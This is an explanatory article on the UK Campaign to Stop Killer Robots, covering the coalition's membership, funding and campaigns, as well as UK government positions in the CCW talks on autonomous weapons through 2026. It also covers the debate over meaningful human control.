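# The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

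## Who is in the British coalition and how it campaigns

The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, also called UK Stop Killer Robots, is the British part of Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign of more than 300 organisations. It is a coalition of British non-governmental organisations (NGOs), joined by some academics, students and technology workers. The coalition wants the British government to support a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and put this demand to Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, in *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021). It wants the treaty to ban weapons that can target people autonomously and to guarantee meaningful human control over all others. Campaigners use "meaningful human control" to mean that people understand a weapon well enough, and limit its targets, area and time of operation enough, to judge the effects of using it.

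### Weapons, law and the Geneva talks

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action. Article 36's *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* uses the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition: systems that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". An ordinary armed drone is different because its pilot, who may be a continent away, still picks the target. Autonomy is a function rather than a type of machine, so a tank, ship or fighter jet could have it. Campaigners meant the phrase "killer robots" to sound like something from a film, and chose it to startle people, as Niamh Healy reported in *UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches universities campaign*.

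International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to every weapon. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Binding rules urgently needed for killer robots* (2024), Human Rights Watch thought it highly uncertain that a machine could do either, since weighing civilian harm against military gain requires human judgement in each case. The ICRC agrees that new rules are urgent. In *Key opportunity to prevent development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, it argues that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but does not provide "all the answers", and that new rules should stop only the most unacceptable ones.

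States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts now works on a draft text. By the group's final session, in September 2026, 76 states wanted to move to negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support.

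### From "UK members" to a UK campaign

Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other NGOs founded the international campaign in October 2012, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigners Kit* (2020). They launched it publicly in London in April 2013. About 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met on 22 April. The next day, a talking robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square while the NGOs delivered a letter to the government, in which they asked Britain to explain its policy and support a ban, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*.

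Article 36, a small British organisation that works on weapons law, pressed the government hardest that week. It issued a memo on British policy, and IBTimes UK reported in *Rage Against The Machines* that it wanted the government to state categorically that Britain would not invest in developing autonomous weapons. A spokesperson for the Ministry of Defence (MOD) replied that there were "no plans to replace skilled military personnel with fully autonomous systems". The spokesperson said that Phalanx, which defends warships against missiles, had an automatic mode, but that a human operator oversaw the whole engagement.

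The London launch did not create a separate British body. When the CCW agreed to hold talks in 2014, Amnesty International UK's *States take first step towards curbing the threat of killer robots* referred only to "UK members of the Campaign", including Article 36, Action on Armed Violence, War on Want and the Campaign Against Arms Trade. These members sent joint letters to the Foreign Secretary before the Geneva meetings, using different return addresses. The April 2015 letter, reproduced in Article 36's *UK should be at the forefront of international discussions* (2015), gave the address of the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK). The letter a year later, in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016), gave Article 36's own office address.

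By the middle of 2020 the members were using a name of their own. On 16 June Verity Coyle (2020) wrote to Wallace "as the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", from UNA-UK's address. That September the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) named a UK steering committee in its evidence to the government's Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy. A job advertisement of February 2024, UNA-UK's *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is recruiting a Coalition Coordinator* (2024), credits coordinators and members with groundwork "over the past four years", which is consistent with a start in 2020. The British body therefore took shape around the first half of 2020, some seven years after the London launch, though the members may have used the name a little before Coyle's letter.

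The demand changed soon afterwards. In spring 2021 the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was still recruiting students to work for a pre-emptive ban on all lethal autonomous weapons. The December letter to Wallace instead used the two-part formula, which would keep some autonomous weapons legal if people had enough control over them.

### Members, money and staff

Amnesty International UK counted 15 organisations in the coalition in its 2020 *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit*, and Healy counted 16 that autumn. The coalition's descriptions of itself from 2022 and 2024 mention NGOs, academics and campaigners but give no number. The international campaign, Stop Killer Robots, lists the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and Scientists for Global Responsibility under the United Kingdom in *Member organisations*, but a British group can join the international campaign without working in the British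 coalition, so the list doesn't establish the coalition's size. Scientists for Global Responsibility does both, and in *UK universities and the further development of killer robots* it describes itself as affiliated to the UK branch.

Five organisations lead the coalition: Amnesty International UK, Article 36, Drone Wars UK, UNA-UK and the UK section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF UK). They made up the steering committee in September 2020, and a representative of each signed the letter to Wallace in December 2021.

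Amnesty brings student groups and a public audience. It displayed a social media filter called "Escape the Scan" at an east London shopping centre to give passers-by a sense of being targeted by a machine, according to Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots*. Article 36 supplies legal and diplomatic expertise, and some of its people have also held roles in the international campaign. Richard Moyes of Article 36 told a House of Lords committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that he was coordinating the international campaign at the time. Elizabeth Minor, who signed the 2021 letter for Article 36, became the international campaign's head of policy in August 2025.

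Drone Wars UK studies armed drones, which it regards as a gateway to autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots Are Coming Unless We Act Now!*, it calls itself a founder member of both the international and the UK campaigns. WILPF UK has the coalition's 2021 paper on technical problems over a weapon's life cycle on its website. Its involvement seems to rest on a few enthusiasts, since it says in *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed* that it supports the campaign and that "some of our members" champion it. UNA-UK, a charity that builds support for the United Nations, hosts the coordinator and handles the hiring.

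The coalition is loose, and its evidence to the Integrated Review included a warning that members might not endorse every point. UNA-UK calls the coalition "the UK chapter of the global campaign" in *Open Letter*, but UNA-UK also belongs to the global campaign directly, and Amnesty International and Article 36 sit on its twelve-member steering committee. The global campaign is a registered association in Geneva, and its donors include the city and canton, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. Three of the six people on its staff page live in London.

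The British coalition runs on much less money. For 2024 UNA-UK offered its coordinator £16,800 for at least 48 days' work, which is £350 a day if the coordinator worked only the minimum. The money came from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a Quaker grant-maker, and any extension depended on performance and further funding. The coordinator was to convene monthly online meetings, keep the records, find new members, lobby the parties before a general election, run the social media accounts and help write grant applications. Maiara Folly held the post in 2021. The job advertisement lists technology workers, academics and groups that suffer discrimination through AI as underrepresented in the coalition, although the coalition's public descriptions give academics and technology workers a prominent place.

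### Universities, technology workers and investors

In 2021 the coalition divided its work into three streams: universities, national advocacy and technology. The national advocacy stream works in Parliament, where the coalition has run an informal cross-party group since the summer of that year. Outside Parliament, the universities stream has produced the most.

Amnesty's toolkit for student groups contains four demands. Each university should publicly commit not to contribute to killer robots, and should back that commitment with a written policy and the means to carry it out. It should make sure its researchers know precisely how others will use their technology. Institutions, departments and individual academics should also sign a pledge by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Healy says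 the coalition launched the stream online on 2 September 2020 with students from 12 universities. In January 2021 it opened the campaign to every British university with an active student group, according to Leyla Manthorpe Rizatepe (2021), in *Are UK universities being drawn into developing autonomous weapons*.

Moyes told the students at the launch that the work would be hard because the uses of research are often ambiguous. Software that recognises objects can steer a driverless car or pick out a military target. Coyle said the aim was for universities to safeguard their innovations, not to shut research down. A freedom of information request showed that Oxford's engineering department had received £129,000 from Rolls-Royce for work on Tempest, a project for a new combat aircraft. Manthorpe Rizatepe, a law student at Oxford and an Amnesty campaigner, conceded that it can be hard to tell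 from a project's title alone how much it contributes to autonomous systems. She proposed, among other things, that a university could ask funders for a contractual guarantee that nobody would use the results in autonomous weapons. She thought this would be easier to win than a refusal of all military money.

In 2021 the coalition advertised for junior fellows to investigate universities more systematically. Each fellow, a student or recent graduate, would investigate two universities, write about five pages on each and present the findings on campus, for a stipend of £980 for 90 hours. The coalition published its own investigation, *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities*, in September 2022. It covers 13 institutions and identifies 65 research programmes whose results were at risk of being used in autonomous weapons or helping to develop them, "even if indirectly".

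That figure does not represent British universities in general, because the coalition picked institutions that had significant MOD funding and links with arms manufacturers or similar firms. "At risk" is also a broad category, for the reason Moyes had given the students. It covers research that might one day contribute to a weapon as well as research close to one. Novara Media's headline, *Students at UK Universities Are Helping Develop Killer Robots*, presented this risk as a fact. The report's complaints about transparency and ethics rules depend less on predicting how a technology will be used. It criticises universities for weak safeguards against military use by whoever acquires the research. Edwards (2023) added that Bristol and Southampton hosted research on the ethics of such weapons alongside projects that risked helping to build them. According to Edwards, the coalition then tried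 "myriad ways" of engaging the university boards.

The coalition copied the international campaign's "tech won't build it" programme, which teaches technology workers and firms about the issue and involves them in lobbying. It told Wallace that workers consistently asked for protection against the weaponisation of their research, and it cited Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk among the industry figures who wanted laws against lethal autonomous weapons. But technology workers were still on the list of missing groups in 2024, which suggests that the programme had recruited few of them.

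The coalition's financial argument to investors is that companies that make autonomous weapons could lose shareholders even before a treaty exists, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies have. The 2021 letter supports this with foreign evidence: German banks and rating agencies that were looking at the issue, and a Norwegian government committee that wanted the country's sovereign wealth fund to drop makers of lethal autonomous weapons. It gives no example of a British fund that had acted.

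### The petition and the polls

On 16 October 2026 the parliamentary website published a petition, *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, which calls for a legally binding treaty and meaningful human control "over every use of force". Its text does not mention the coalition, but its creator is Andy Bailey, and UNA-UK reported that an Andy Bailey spoke for the UK arm of Stop Killer Robots at a Westminster roundtable in 2025. The demand also matches the coalition's, so the petition is very probably a campaigner's, even if it is not formally the campaign's. By 4 November it had 212 signatures. The government responds at 10,000, and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000. To reach 10,000 before it closes on 16 April 2027, the petition would need about 60 signatures a day from 4 November, and it averaged 11 a day in its first weeks.

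Polls show far wider agreement, though answering one takes far less effort. In 2018 Ipsos MORI surveyed 26 countries for the international campaign, asking about weapons that could select and kill targets without human intervention (Amnesty International Canada, *Public opposition to killer robots grows*). Across all the countries, 61% opposed them. Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots*, which covers the same poll, puts opposition at 54% in Britain, 52% in the United States and 59% in France. Two thirds of opponents worried that such weapons would cross a moral line, and just over half worried that nobody would be accountable for them. A near-identical survey in January 2017 found 56% opposed, but it covered 23 countries, so some of the rise may come from the change of countries.

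The British result predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, and it measures reactions to a short description of a weapon that few respondents are likely to have thought about. It is decent evidence that many people dislike the idea of a machine deciding whom to kill, but not much evidence of their views on a treaty. The British government also promises human involvement in the use of lethal force, so someone who told Ipsos they opposed these weapons could side with the campaign or with the MOD.

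## The dispute over a treaty and Britain's record at the UN

A newer poll did ask about a treaty. In October 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, published a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). However, "control" could cover almost any restriction. Since 2013 the British government has resisted using a new treaty to control these weapons.

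### The campaign's case

The coalition summarised its case in the letter to Wallace of 3 December 2021. Besides the bans, the treaty it proposed would place "positive obligations" on states to keep weapons under effective control.

The first argument made by the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is about dignity. The coalition saw a "clear moral red line in reducing people to objects" for machines to sense and kill. It would want to ban even a weapon that never confused a civilian with a soldier, because the weapon would still kill people when sensor readings matched a profile.

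For its second argument, the coalition told Wallace that nobody could ensure that a system targeting people would respect the principle of distinction between civilians and combatants. Part of the difficulty is that a soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, becomes illegal to attack but may not look very different to a sensor. The coalition later raised a concern about discrimination, asking in UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*, which covers 2022, whether the government would accept weapons that identify targets by biometrics, or by perceived gender, race or age.

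The coalition also wrote in the letter that earlier disarmament treaties had prevented weapons from spreading widely and had reduced the risks to soldiers as well as civilians. It presumably mentioned soldiers with the MOD in mind. The letter doesn't name any treaties, but the obvious candidates are the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers and the separate conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

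### The government's case

The government gave its most complete brief reply in 2022, in written answer HL2033 to the Bishop of Oxford, which UNA-UK quotes. The government said that international humanitarian law already provides a "framework for regulation". It added that because states had not agreed on definitions, "a legal instrument would have to ban undefined systems", and this would affect "legitimate research" on AI and autonomy.

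In other answers that summer, the government still called for "clear international norms" and said that weapons without meaningful and "context-appropriate" human involvement were unacceptable. It argued that a commander who attacks indiscriminately already breaks the law, whether the weapon is a robot or an artillery shell. A treaty on autonomous weapons, by contrast, would have to define a technology that is still changing, and the definition could soon be out of date.

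The government prefers the CCW. In *Autonomous Weapons*, the Foreign Office minister Doughty (2025) called it "inclusive, expert and consensus based" and said its conclusions would therefore have "the most meaningful impact". The United States, Russia and China all belong to it. A modest rule that those three accepted might change more on the battlefield than a strict one among countries that would never have built the weapons.

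### Gaps, definitions and research

The argument about civilians makes it harder for the campaign to show that existing law has gaps. If nobody can use a weapon in a way that distinguishes civilians from fighters, existing law already forbids its use, as the government says. The dignity argument avoids this problem, because the coalition accepts that humanitarian law does not yet prohibit autonomous weapons merely for targeting people, and thinks it should. The two sides therefore seem to agree that an accurate machine for killing soldiers could be lawful. The government has said little about whether it should be. According to UNA-UK, when the bishop asked for the government's view of the specific ethical problems of targeting humans, it replied only that it was aware in general terms of concerns about misuse and breaches of the law.

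For other autonomous weapons, the law lacks detail. Humanitarian law specifies what an attacker must achieve, but not how well an operator must understand a system, or for how long and over how large an area it may search for targets. States answer these questions for themselves, partly through weapons reviews, the legal checks on new weapons that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. The coalition complains that these reviews are not transparent. At a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference in September 2026, Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

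The expert group had just tried to supply some of this detail. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the same meeting that the group had agreed by consensus on a requirement for human judgement and control, on measures to make a weapon's effects understandable, and on accountability. Britain welcomed the result, which is hard to reconcile with the view that existing law needs no elaboration. This doesn't settle the argument for a treaty, because a non-binding document could elaborate the law too. But such a document could not impose the proposed ban on targeting people, because guidelines cannot make a lawful weapon unlawful.

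The objection about definitions has weakened over time. The coalition called it a mischaracterisation in 2022, arguing that negotiators would work out common definitions as part of their task. It added that the government, having declared some systems unacceptable, would have to write definitions for its own use anyway. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a "characterization" of lethal autonomous weapons.

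The government was right that the wording matters. In January 2026 the chair's draft covered systems that can "identify" as well as "select and engage" targets. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers feared the extra verb would narrow the text. Presumably a weapon that attacked targets identified by another system might then escape the rules. Still, states had a text to argue over, which is enough to begin negotiating.

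In its best-known reply to the claim that law on autonomous weapons would hold back innovation, the campaign points to the government's position on ships. Responding to a House of Lords committee report on the law of the sea, the government said it would legislate for remotely piloted and autonomous vessels "when parliamentary time allows", to "prevent regulatory hurdles becoming a blocker for the pace of innovation". The coalition found this "wholly at odds" with the claim about weapons.

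The charge is only half fair. Maritime law was written for ships with people on board, so a new law for uncrewed vessels would permit things that the old rules obstruct, while a weapons treaty would mostly forbid things. Someone can consistently want the new maritime law and fear the treaty. But the comparison does refute any general claim that new law is bad for innovation.

The fear for research also has some basis. The 2021 letter called for a ban on *developing* weapons that can target people, and for a promise that the products of publicly funded research would never be used in lethal autonomous weapons. The coalition's report on universities shows how much research might one day be relevant to such a weapon. The effect on research would depend heavily on how a treaty was drafted. The January text let states develop and acquire prohibited systems for training and countermeasures, an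 exception that the chair said came from the cluster munitions convention and that some observers saw as a loophole. Neither that exception nor a ban on finished weapons would obviously affect a university laboratory working on object recognition.

### Rivals and the consensus rule

By September 2026, 130 states had expressed general support for a legally binding instrument (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The international campaign's director told Newsweek that only about a dozen opposed one (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). Those opposed included the United States, Russia and Israel. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It is not going to sign the campaign's treaty in the foreseeable future.

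Britain's record suggests that a treaty can be worth having even if the great powers stay out. In a November 2025 working paper, the United Kingdom (2025) called the conventions on mines and cluster munitions "a crucial part of the humanitarian disarmament architecture" and promised to keep encouraging states to join. The United States, Russia and China belong to neither. If Britain thinks those treaties are useful without these powers, it can't reject a treaty on autonomous weapons simply because they wouldn't join.

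The same paper contains evidence for the other side. According to the paper, more states would soon be bound only by the CCW's weaker rules on mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states were leaving the mine ban at the time because they feared Russia. Members of a treaty can abandon its limits when a dangerous neighbour has not joined, and armies probably expect autonomous weapons to be more useful than mines were. A treaty without Russia would do little to protect British soldiers from Russian weapons. It could still slow the spread of autonomous weapons to other armies and armed groups, which is closer to what the coalition claimed in 2021. Britain would also give up less than under a total ban, since it could keep missile defences and other systems aimed at objects, provided people had enough control over them.

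The government's faith in consensus is harder to defend. Løvold notes that the CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003. States negotiated both the mine ban and the cluster munitions convention outside the CCW. When the CCW's members renewed the expert group's mandate in 2023, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* argued that after ten years of talks only a mandate to negotiate binding law would be meaningful progress. Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, whose British section helps to lead the coalition. The members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

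The expert group's report of September 2026 is the best evidence for the government's position. Russia and the United States accepted a text that requires human judgement and control, which a treaty conference they boycotted could not have achieved. Their acceptance came with concessions. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Consensus has produced language that the main military powers can accept, but no new CCW protocol in more than twenty years.

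### Britain's conduct from 2013 to 2025

Britain has opposed a ban since the campaign began. In May 2013, a month after the London launch, the UN Human Rights Council discussed a proposal by Christof Heyns, its expert on unlawful killings, for a moratorium on the weapons. Britain replied that it did not support a ban and that existing law was sufficient. Its position had barely changed by 2018, when it rejected the coalition members' call for a ban and told the expert group that it was "not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate", according to UNA-UK.

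In 2022 Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed that the expert group adopt a set of non-binding principles and good practices as an alternative to a treaty. That October Britain also joined 70 states in a statement that Austria read to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The statement, which the United States also joined, expressed concern about autonomous weapons and stressed human control, but did not commit its signatories to a treaty.

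Britain then voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. These votes are limited evidence of support for a treaty. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the 2024 one arranged informal talks in New York, so a government could back both and still think existing law was enough.

During the New York talks in May 2025, Britain helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW "the international community's best opportunity to make progress". Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* says the real purpose was to stop states from taking the issue away from Geneva. This is a critic's interpretation, though the statement's wording is consistent with it.

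A chance to make progress in Geneva came in September 2025, when Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that the expert group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin them within the CCW. Sixteen NATO members signed the statement, including France, Germany, Italy and Norway. Britain did not sign, although it had praised the CCW that spring. Other allies, including Canada and Poland, did not sign either.

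Article 36 drew attention to this. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, had told the General Assembly a year earlier that armies were using AI "without agreed rules" and that Britain would lead again. Yet his government would not sign what Article 36 called "a very low level of ask". Article 36 blamed a lack of political direction and the "knee-jerk anxiety" of officials. Outsiders can't easily check that explanation, but the refusal to sign clearly didn't match Starmer's speech.

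Article 36 was also asking for less than the coalition wants. It considers a ban on weapons that target people critical, but admitted that the draft did not contain one and that this was unlikely to change soon. Signing would have committed Britain to negotiate on human control but not on that ban, which is the other half of the coalition's demand.

In November an MP asked the Foreign Office whether it supported negotiations for a treaty in 2027. Doughty replied on the 13th that the CCW was the right forum and that Britain supported the expert group's existing mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", but he did not say yes or no. In a working paper eight days later, Britain called the draft the best opportunity to move forward and said it wanted to use it for "further discussions and deliberations", where the 42 had said "negotiations". Britain also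 regretted that the members' meeting that month had dealt only with administration.

### The review conference of November 2026

Automated Decision Research counted Britain among the 26 countries that spoke five times or more at the expert group's March 2026 session. After the group adopted its report, Britain told the preparatory meeting that it wanted a new mandate that built on the results and could "command broad support". It did not mention negotiations or a binding instrument. Austria spoke next and said that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing.

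In October seven other countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

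On 29 October the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Britain therefore either voted for the resolution or abstained, and its earlier votes make a yes much more likely. An "instrument" could be a treaty or something weaker.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the text was then weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to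 explain. At about two on Saturday morning the draft said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

They have two years to do so, and the result could be binding or optional, according to *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (Foulkes, 2026). Negotiators told Foulkes that this was better than nothing. *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026), written for Action on Armed Violence, one of the campaign's early British members, called it a failure after 13 years of talks. Little had changed since the coalition's 2021 letter, which urged Britain to seize on a proposal for the expert group to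 "negotiate and adopt by consensus an instrument". Five years later the CCW settled for a weaker version of that phrase.

Britain reportedly joined France and Germany at the conference in backing negotiations that would leave the instrument's legal status for later. This rests on a single report, and Britain's September statement is consistent with it but does not go as far. If the report is right, Britain changed its position on procedure, having refused a negotiating mandate in 2018 and avoided the word "negotiations" as recently as November 2025. Its new position would be close to the one France and Germany had signed up to 14 months earlier, when the 42 states also spoke of "an instrument" without saying that it must be binding. It would not mean that Britain had accepted the need for a treaty, still less a ban on weapons that target people.

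Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. In 2021 the coalition had asked Britain to work for a treaty whatever the CCW decided, and in 2022 it asked Britain to take part in any treaty talks held elsewhere. Britain eventually joined the mine and cluster munitions treaties that other states had started outside the CCW, but it has so far argued for keeping talks on autonomous weapons within the CCW.

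## The dispute over what counts as human control

Any instrument agreed in Geneva will need a rule on how much control people must keep over a weapon. The British government and the campaign both want such control but disagree about what it requires. The government has changed its wording several times since 2017, and since 2024 the MOD has used the campaign's phrase for human control.

### From "higher-level intent" to "context-appropriate"

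The older British definitions appear in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a manual for commanders and planning staff. An automated system follows fixed rules in response to sensor input, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can choose how to achieve the result its commander wants. The ministry added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that such systems were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all".

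This definition made the promise easy to keep. A drone that matched camera images to a stored picture of a tank and attacked whatever fitted would choose its own targets, but the MOD could class it as automated because it would not understand anyone's intent. Article 36 called the definition "narrow and futuristic" in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, and warned that it gave free rein to weapons in which algorithms repeatedly make the targeting choices. A House of Lords committee on AI said in 2018 that the definition was "clearly out of step" with those of other countries, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*.

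The MOD shifted its position slightly that year. In a note on human-machine teaming, it kept the definition but added that it was more useful to think of autonomy as relative, in terms of how much of a task a machine can do and how to balance that against direct human control. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) credits pressure from parliamentarians and civil society for the change. Article 36 advised officials not to rush into a new definition, but to work out first what control people need over the choice of targets and the time and place of an attack.

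Ministers made promises that sounded stricter than the doctrine. In January 2019 Earl Howe, answering for the MOD, promised that people would always control the operation of British weapons, as "an absolute guarantee of oversight and authority for weapons release". In March 2021 the government's Integrated Review announced a large expansion of military AI. A few months earlier General Sir Nick Carter, the head of the armed forces, had told Sky News that an army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots. In *The Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021), the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked whether policy on lethal autonomous weapons had changed.

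By November, ministers had shifted to promising "context-appropriate human involvement", a position that UNA-UK called "comparatively more ambiguous". The new phrase did not imply, as Howe's guarantee had, that somebody would authorise each firing. The government never formally dropped the pledge on fully autonomous weapons, and in an answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament, it called its position "clear and unchanged". But the MOD has since withdrawn the 2017 manual, and the government later declined a Lords committee's request for a new definition. The UK Government's *Characterization of LAWS*, a 2023 statement to the expert group, argued that definitions risked "drawing arbitrary lines".

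### The 2022 policy and the campaign's response

On 15 June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* together with a policy paper. The strategy contains a five-step scale from "human operated" to "highly autonomous", where a system makes independent decisions within goals that people have set. The appropriate level of oversight varies with the system, the mission and the circumstances.

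The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) set out its policy on weapons in an annex to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). It declared that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement are "not acceptable", and in the same sentence repeated its pledge not to develop fully autonomous weapons. Without the old definition, this comes close to a promise that Britain will not build weapons with less human involvement than the MOD thinks appropriate. This involvement could be real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters".

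Members of the coalition first responded in a joint statement, Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*. They were glad that the MOD still recognised a line that machines should not cross, accepted ethics as well as law as a guide to where to draw it, and had dropped the "sci-fi-esque" definition. They also noted the promise that human authority, responsibility and accountability would always be present when British forces used these weapons.

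The members mainly objected that context-appropriate involvement "could mean almost anything", which left the public to trust the military's judgement. They wanted limits on how long a weapon operates and over what area, because a user needs those to judge what an attack might do. They also wanted users to understand a weapon's target profile, the pattern of sensor data that triggers an attack, and to know what else might match it by mistake. Machine learning makes that harder because a learned profile is not a list of rules that a user can read. The MOD had mentioned neither requirement, and it had taken no position on whether a machine may automatically fire on a human being.

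The members also complained that ministers had written the policy without consulting the public. The MOD had spent 18 months consulting more than 100 experts, but on general ethical principles for military AI. Its ethics advisory panel included Richard Moyes of Article 36, who had campaigned for years on lethal autonomous weapons. However, the MOD recorded in the policy paper that the panel had no part in its policy on those weapons.

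The campaign could take some comfort from the end of the statement, which describes the policy as so vague that little in it would stop Britain from joining a treaty process led by others.

### Control set in advance

That summer, peers used written questions to get more detail. In one, HL2032, the Bishop of Oxford asked when human supervision would be an unnecessary constraint, and whether a person would supervise every decision to kill. Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, replied that people could have rigorous control over a system "without always requiring some form of real-time human supervision". She gave the example of a ship whose defences might have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. She did not assure him that a person would supervise every decision to kill.

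According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022), Goldie's reply to HL2031, the bishop's question about the ethics of targeting people, also proposed a compendium of good practice covering each stage of a weapon's life. Lord Clement-Jones asked in HL2086 how officers would learn which weapons and uses were acceptable. Goldie answered that the MOD was still developing the concept, but that serving military lawyers review every new weapon and their conclusions go into the instructions for using it.

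The coalition agreed with more of the government's position than its slogans might suggest. In UNA-UK's analysis of the government's answers, the coalition accepted that people can exercise meaningful control in advance by limiting a weapon's targets, area and time of operation. It objected that the government would not say where the limits lay, and that outsiders could not check them. Weapons reviews also have a narrower purpose than the campaign would like, because lawyers test a weapon against existing law and cannot reject it merely because it targets people.

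A peer later asked whether users must understand a weapon's effects in each specific context. The MOD's reply, on Parallel Parliament, was that it would train commanders and operators to understand "the appropriate parameters of use", which stopped short of confirming that requirement. In November 2022 Goldie was more definite, saying that weapons that identify people using only biometrics and perceived gender, race and age were "very unlikely" to comply with humanitarian law. This was a real concession to the campaign's concern about discrimination, but it did not cover a weapon that combined such data with the detection of a rifle.

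### A warship and a loitering munition

A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound, or more than about 1.7 kilometres a second at sea level. If a warship's radar detects one 30 kilometres away, the crew have less than 20 seconds to respond. If they have already chosen the sector to watch and the speed and course that mark an object as a threat, and switched the defences to automatic, the system fires without anyone approving the shot.

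Under the MOD's standard, this is control through operating parameters. The campaign can accept it too, because the target is an object, the defences cover a limited area, and the crew know what will trigger them and can switch them off. The campaign would still expect the crew to know what else might fit the target profile. For example, if they lower the speed threshold to catch slower missiles, an aircraft might fit the profile.

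A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an operator sets one to search a square of ten kilometres by ten for up to four hours for anyone who matches the profile of an armed adult. The operator has set the parameters but does not know whom the munition will kill, or when, or where in the square. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) says the campaign is concerned because sensor processing, rather than a person, determines the exact target, time and place. A farmer with a shotgun might match the profile, as might a soldier trying to surrender with a rifle still on his back.

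The campaign would ban this weapon because it targets people, and a smaller square or a shorter flight would make no difference. The MOD's position is less clear. Its lawyers might well refuse the launch, since civilians could enter the square at any time during the four hours. But the 2022 policy does not rule out a launch limited to one trench and ten minutes, in a place that all civilians have left. A lawyer could still object that the munition cannot recognise surrender. Better sensors might one day meet that objection, but the campaign would still object to a weapon that targets people.

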